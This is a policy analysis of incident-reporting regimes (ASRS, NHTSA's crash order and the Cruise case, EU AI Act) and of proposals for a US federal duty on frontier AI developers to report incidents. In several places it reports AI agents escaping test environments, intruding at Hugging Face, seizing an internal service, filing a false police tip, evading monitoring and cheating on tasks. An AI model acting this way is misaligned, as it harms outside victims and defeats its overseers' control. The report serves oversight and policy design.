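The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the limits of this protection. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and find the person at fault. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person filed a report on time, broke the rule inadvertently and had no other violation in the previous five years. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

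By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. Some alerts led to small repairs. For example, after one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) also credits ASRS reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it depends on the FAA, airports and airlines to act.

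No one knows how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying became much safer over those decades, but aircraft, training and traffic control also improved. The number of reports doesn't show ASRS's effect either, because it depends partly on how many flights there are. It fell by 39 percent from 2019 to 2020, mainly because the pandemic grounded flights, and had nearly recovered by 2023.

### The crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

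The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made reporting compulsory for automated vehicles. Its Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021, applies to named companies that make or operate cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In 2023 it worked as follows:

1. A company learned of a crash in which the system had been in use within 30 seconds of impact.
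2. It had to report the crash within one day if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, if an air bag inflated or if a vehicle needed towing.
3. It had to update that report within 10 days.
4. It reported less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month.
5. NHTSA published the data, and could demand more information or open a defect investigation that might end in a recall.

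In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

The best-known violation was by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

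California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, although Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to file more detailed reports for at least two years. Two months later, in an agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

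These federal penalties were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise lost the right to operate within weeks, which hurt it far more. It also recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how their software behaved after a collision. The recall improved safety, but the crash could have led to it even without a reporting duty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise offers little evidence of whether penalties make a company's later reports more honest.

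The order has given officials and the public more information, but the crash totals are a poor way to compare companies. NHTSA does not adjust them for the distance each company's cars have driven. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints.

### Which features help, and where they conflict

Independent analysis has the broadest support. Identity theft fell more where companies had to tell a regulator, and OSHA publicized violations that its own inspectors had found. State and local governments were probably responsible for much of whatever the toxics register achieved. In each case, someone other than the company could judge the information and act on it.

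Public disclosure works when the people who read it can put pressure on the company. Unionised workers could press their employers for changes, and greenhouse gas reporting had a stronger effect at plants owned by publicly traded firms, whose shareholders could apply pressure. By contrast, most customers of a retailer that had a data breach kept shopping there.

The evidence on protection and penalties is weaker. ASRS receives about 400 reports per working day, which suggests that protection encourages people to report, but there is no comparable system without protection to test this against. Officials can punish an incomplete report, as they did with Cruise, but hospitals often failed to make required reports at all. Customers' right to sue, a different kind of penalty, had the smallest benefit of the provisions Kesari studied.

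Some of these features conflict:

- Publicity about a named company puts pressure on it, but a reporter who expects bad publicity has a reason to stay silent. ASRS avoids this by publishing accounts without names, which also gives up the pressure that made OSHA's press releases effective.
- Penalties discourage silence but can also discourage candour. The FAA's rules limit this problem by sparing people who promptly report honest mistakes, while leaving crimes and accidents open to punishment.
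- A short deadline brings early warning, but the first account is likely to be incomplete. Officials need to distinguish a report that is incomplete because the facts are still unknown from one like Cruise's, which left out facts the company knew.
- A broad definition of an incident catches more warning signs but can bury the serious ones. This seems to have happened with notices to consumers about low-risk breaches. ASRS handles a large volume because trained analysts sort the reports before passing them on.

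### How far the results carry over to AI developers

The table compares each kind of evidence with the situation of AI developers.

| Evidence | How strong it is | What differs for AI developers | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification laws | Moderate for identity theft, mixed for company security | Victims of an AI intrusion can protect themselves, but contained incidents have no outside victim to notify | Partly, for intrusions |
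| OSHA press releases | Strong design, one setting | No routine inspections find AI incidents | Partly, if outsiders verify the facts |
| Greenhouse gas reporting | Good evidence that firms shifted emissions | Developers can move work between models and contractors | Well, as a warning about thresholds |
| Hospital reporting | Good evidence of missed incidents, none on cause | Test transcripts are easier to search than hospital wards | Well, as a warning about counts |
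| SEC cyber rule | Good on timing, none on security | Materiality to investors is a poor measure of danger | Little |
| ASRS | Long experience, no causal estimate | Too few developers for real anonymity | Partly, for individual employees |
| Crash-reporting order | A few cases, no causal estimate | Most tests happen out of public view | Well, for enforcement |

The most important difference between frontier AI and these other industries is that it has so few developers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but readers would recognize OpenAI in an account of the Hugging Face breach even with its name removed. Having so few developers also makes the effects of reporting harder to measure. Researchers could compare 50 states as they adopted breach notification laws, but a single large incident could distort any comparison of five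 or six AI developers.

On the other hand, AI developers watch each other closely, so one company's disclosure may affect the others more than a local press release affects nearby factories. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI's admission had alerted it to a problem. OSHA's publicity probably worked through workers' demands instead. Researchers at AI companies may have similar leverage, since their skills are scarce and they can easily find other jobs, but no study has tested this.

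Another difference is how quickly AI models are replaced. Romanosky and colleagues found the clearest fall in identity theft about a year after a law took effect, and Johnson followed workplaces for up to three years. A frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period, so a report about one model's behavior can quickly become outdated. But many of the failures of 2026 involved test environments, monitoring and the handling of alerts, which a developer carries over from one model to the next. Reports about these practices should stay useful for longer.

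Developers might respond to thresholds as the power plants did. State laws mostly cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could avoid having to report incidents by running risky experiments on smaller models. No developer is known to have done this, though Anthropic's July disclosure included a model too small for the state laws to cover.

Automated vehicles are the closest match to frontier AI because a few companies develop them, change their software often and hold most of the records of what went wrong. The Cruise case suggests that officials can enforce honest reporting in such an industry if they can check the company's account against other evidence. A crash on a public street leaves a victim and often witnesses, unlike an incident contained within an AI developer's own servers.

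## Proposals for a federal reporting duty

In October 2026 the White House began designing a way for developers to report incidents. Hoefer reports that the Super Intelligence Force, at its first formal meeting, gave the job to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The process will depend on companies' cooperation unless Congress passes a law to support it. Four research groups and OpenAI have proposed parts of a firmer system.

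Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked for standard protocols for reporting incidents that involve internal models. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called for mandatory reporting. Eight months earlier, Janet Egan, who co-wrote it, had joined colleagues in advising officials only to prepare a plan for mandatory information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), offer the most detailed design for a reporting duty.

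In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law under which companies would report critical safety incidents involving deployed models. By September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer also wanted a duty to notify victims of incidents that happen during development and testing (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has focused on where to collect reports. In 2023 it recommended a Department of Homeland Security database of breaches, failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour, according to Virtualization Review's *Scientists Seek Government Database to Track Harm from Rising 'AI Incidents'* (2023). FAS is not in the table because a database alone does not establish who must report what.

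| Choice | Covino and colleagues, IAPS | CNAS | Arnold and Llerena, LawAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents? | No threshold, but a list of boundary violations for Congress to ask about | Serious failures, including misalignment | Surprising behaviour, dangerous abilities, and safety or security failures | Break-ins at other organisations; OpenAI is still defining the rest |
| Internal models? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in June; yes for break-ins by September |
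| Who receives reports? | Federal and state agencies | Federal government | Agencies able to act on them, with sharing between states and Washington | Victims and the federal government |
| How fast? | A standard protocol would set deadlines | No deadline given | A short notice first where speed matters, then a full report | "Prompt" notice to victims |
| What must a report contain? | A standard protocol would decide | Also how the company monitors and secures its models | Enough detail to judge the cause and the response | No list given |

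### Which events count

A rule can require a report when a model causes harm, when it nearly does, or whenever it acts outside its permissions. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the events most likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if nobody was hurt. They reason that if a law required reports only after mass casualties or enormous damage, officials would learn little from those reports that they would not learn anyway.

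Their test fits the purpose of reporting, but a company would find parts of it hard to apply. Whether behaviour is surprising depends on what the staff expected, and a developer that expects its models to cheat might report nothing. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let an agency refine the definition by regulation, which could take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a critique of the OpenAI blueprint of the same title, points out that four years after Congress passed its cyber reporting law for critical infrastructure, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

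Congress could avoid some of the delay by putting a starting list of reportable incidents in the statute. Covino and colleagues provide a good one in the questions they want Congress to ask developers about how often a model escaped its test environment, entered a system without permission, obtained credentials that nobody had issued to it, evaded monitoring or changed its own permissions.

The reporting threshold greatly affects which incidents officials hear about. The narrow rule in the next table is the one Lehane proposed for notifying victims. It applies when a model gets past another organisation's security without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The broad rule uses the NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident, which covers breaches of an operator's "explicit or implicit" limits.

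| Event | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Report | Report |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | No report, because the form was open to the public | Probably a report, depending on what limits the task implied |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of an internal service, found on 5 July | No report, because the service belonged to OpenAI | Report |

Of these three events, the narrow rule covers only the one that the victim had already announced. It would be more useful for break-ins that victims have not noticed, like some of Anthropic's, but it gives no warning while a problem is still confined to the company.

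The police tip is a difficult case even for the broad rule. Anthropic's instructions had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so a rule that covered only explicit permissions would probably miss the tip. The list from Covino and colleagues would probably miss it too. The word "implicit" could bring the tip in, but it would also lead to arguments about what a developer meant.

A broad rule could also overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. CNAS cites METR's finding that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successful attempts at METR's hardest tasks. Suppose a developer's models successfully complete 60,000 such tasks in a year and every case of cheating is reportable. At that rate, the developer would file at least 10,000 reports, about 27 a day, and an analyst could easily overlook a report of a hijacked server.

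A federal reporting duty should treat serious and minor events differently. Developers could report each serious event separately and send a regular count of minor ones, sorted by type. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for similar reasons and would let companies combine and anonymise some information. Near misses could go into either group, depending on how much harm was likely. To allow fair comparisons, each count would need to include the number of test runs the company had checked.

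### Internal models and smaller developers

OpenAI's June blueprint left out internal models, and so did *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which recommended a mandatory system for incidents after deployment. The Hugging Face breach showed the weakness of covering only deployed models. One of the two models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI could have argued that the other was not deployed either, because it was a test copy with safeguards turned off.

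Officials who hear only about released models also get their information late. CNAS put the gap between internal and public models at two months in early 2026 and expected it to matter more as progress accelerated. CNAS and IAPS suggest that the White House extend the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 to internal models. The president could do that without Congress, but the change would not create a duty to report because the framework is voluntary.

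OpenAI wants federal safety rules to apply only to the "handful" of laboratories with the most capable systems. Critics suspect that expensive federal rules would still shield those laboratories from newcomers. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. She argues that whether the blueprint protects small companies depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for compliance.

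An incident report costs a company much less than an audit, and is needed only after something has gone wrong. Monitoring to find incidents costs more than reporting them. Congress could require every frontier developer to report the incidents it finds, and demand the most intensive monitoring only from the largest. The FRONTIER Act divides other duties this way. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the Act, estimates that the bill's top tier contains roughly five companies.

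The threshold should decide which companies the rule covers, and incidents involving any of a covered company's models should count. A threshold for each model might exclude cases like the false police tip, which came from one of Anthropic's small models. Start-ups that have never trained a frontier model would have no extra work, since the rule would not apply to them.

### Who receives the reports

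*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and distinguished between those that send reports to a regulator and those that send them to a body that does not regulate. A regulator can order a company to fix a problem, but a company reporting to one has more reason to be guarded in what it writes. CAISI is closer to a non-regulator, since it cannot punish a developer.

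CAISI may lack the staff to handle the reports it receives. CNAS puts CAISI's annual budget at about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK AI Security Institute. An agency that files away a warning it doesn't understand can do harm, because the public assumes someone is watching and the company can later say it told the government. In May, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists areas that still need work, including information sharing and the division of responsibilities.

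More money would help CAISI, and CNAS cites recommendations of between $59 million and $100 million a year. The small number of frontier developers also makes the task manageable, provided that they report minor incidents as totals. Federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, could analyse some of the incident reports. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, and the Federation of American Scientists recommended them for testing models in its October proposal.

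Michael's role raises a different worry, that an administration could use reports to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon, where he works, has already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a Commerce Department letter took two of the company's models off the market. A candid report would give officials material they could use to justify another such letter. A competitor with better political connections might report the same failure and face no government action.

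Congress could reduce this danger by directing reports to an office without enforcement powers and restricting how other agencies use them. It could also require copies for the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, who would then notice if officials treated similar incidents differently. An official who had read a report could still find another legal ground for acting against the company. But officials can already act on partial information, as they did against Anthropic in June without comparable reports on its competitors. A duty that applied to every developer would at least let officials compare incidents across companies.

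Victims need information more urgently than most officials do. Lehane's proposal would give them prompt written notice, whereas the October federal guidance only recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises that guidance for leaving victims exposed. Other companies would also benefit from warnings. Covino and colleagues propose an exchange in which the main model and cloud providers would jointly detect and disrupt hostile agents.

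### Deadlines and the European rules

Arnold and Llerena would allow a short notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. Anthropic's experience supports this, because a single early deadline would have put its mistaken July explanation on the official record. Companies should be able to correct an honest first report without penalty.

They also think that many events, including some like the Hugging Face breach, could have relaxed deadlines. That seems too lenient for the first notice. The intrusion at Hugging Face began only six days after OpenAI's discovery on 5 July, so a slower notice would have reached officials too late. The deadline would also need to run from when staff first had good reason to suspect an incident. If it ran from when senior managers understood what had happened, a company with poor internal communication would get more time to report.

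The European Union already has staged deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies a way to meet the duty. It sets these limits for a first report, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

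- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Its future form is less certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* described OpenAI's September proposals as close to a European system that the EU had just agreed to "thin out".

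Europe's definition shares some of the gaps in American state law. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that a German wiki full of AI agents fits neither the category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. The Act mainly governs models on the European market, so it is also unclear how far it covers a model that an American company uses only internally. Even so, European officials may learn of incidents that US federal law does not require companies to report. The Act permits confidential information sharing with other countries by agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision.

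### What a report contains and who can read it

A date and a short summary would not tell officials whether an incident came from a careless test or a dangerous model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful report would answer, including:

- how secure the test environment was, and how hard it was to escape
- what instructions and incentives the model had
- how the company detected the incident, and how long that took
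- whether staff had seen similar behaviour before
- when the company plans to restart the work, and with what safeguards

The question about earlier behaviour could have revealed the warning signs OpenAI had in May and June well before its August report did. Arnold and Llerena also propose giving officials investigative powers, because nobody can predict before an incident every question that officials will need to ask. CNAS proposes that companies also report information about their monitoring, so that officials can judge how much that monitoring is likely to miss.

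Detailed incident reports could help attackers. If OpenAI had explained the flaw in the proxy software before a patch existed, its report would have shown attackers how to target everyone else who used the program. A government archive of these reports would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

A sensible rule would exclude working exploits from the archive. The developer would send the technical details to the software's maker, perhaps through the Treasury's clearinghouse, and tell the reporting agency what its AI agents had done with the flaw. The public could read the rest after a patch was available. Some risk would remain, because attackers who know even the name of a vulnerable product know where to look. But if the developer told nobody, other users of the program would stay exposed to a flaw that an AI agent had already found.

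Companies will also want to protect trade secrets. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint would let developers decide what to remove from their own transparency reports, under exceptions "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests that developers file complete versions with a regulator in confidence. The same arrangement would suit incident reports, since officials could check whether a company had removed trade secrets or information that was merely embarrassing.

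It is less clear how much should be published. Arnold and Llerena value public discussion, and point out that outside experts quickly identified important gaps in the first accounts of the Hugging Face breach. Anonymous summaries would protect companies only a little, because so few companies develop frontier models. One compromise would be to name the company when its model harmed outsiders and publish only totals for contained incidents. Developers could still choose to publish more, as OpenAI did when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. Under a voluntary framework like this, the company decides which cases the public sees.

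### Protection from liability

A badly designed reporting duty could make companies search less for incidents. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks has nothing to report and creates no record for a plaintiff to use. Anthropic found its January intrusion only because it went back through old transcripts, which a cautious lawyer might have advised against.

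Congress could remove that advantage by requiring a minimum level of monitoring. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies have reason to skip risk assessments if the law sets no minimum standard for them. Lehane also supports a legal duty to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Stronger whistleblower protection, which Egan and colleagues recommended in 2025, would help expose a company that ignored its staff's findings. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information now attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent, so a universal duty would also be fairer.

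The proposals differ on how far to protect companies that report. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm. CNAS would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to AI risks, including misalignment, to remove legal barriers to sharing information. CNAS also welcomed Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would bar the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it.

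Moran's approach protects candour without excusing the conduct behind an incident. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI using its own records of the intrusion. A victim that had not noticed an intrusion would be in a weaker position, because the developer's report might be the only clear account of what happened. Congress could address this by making the notice to victims a separate document, outside the protection, that they could use in court.
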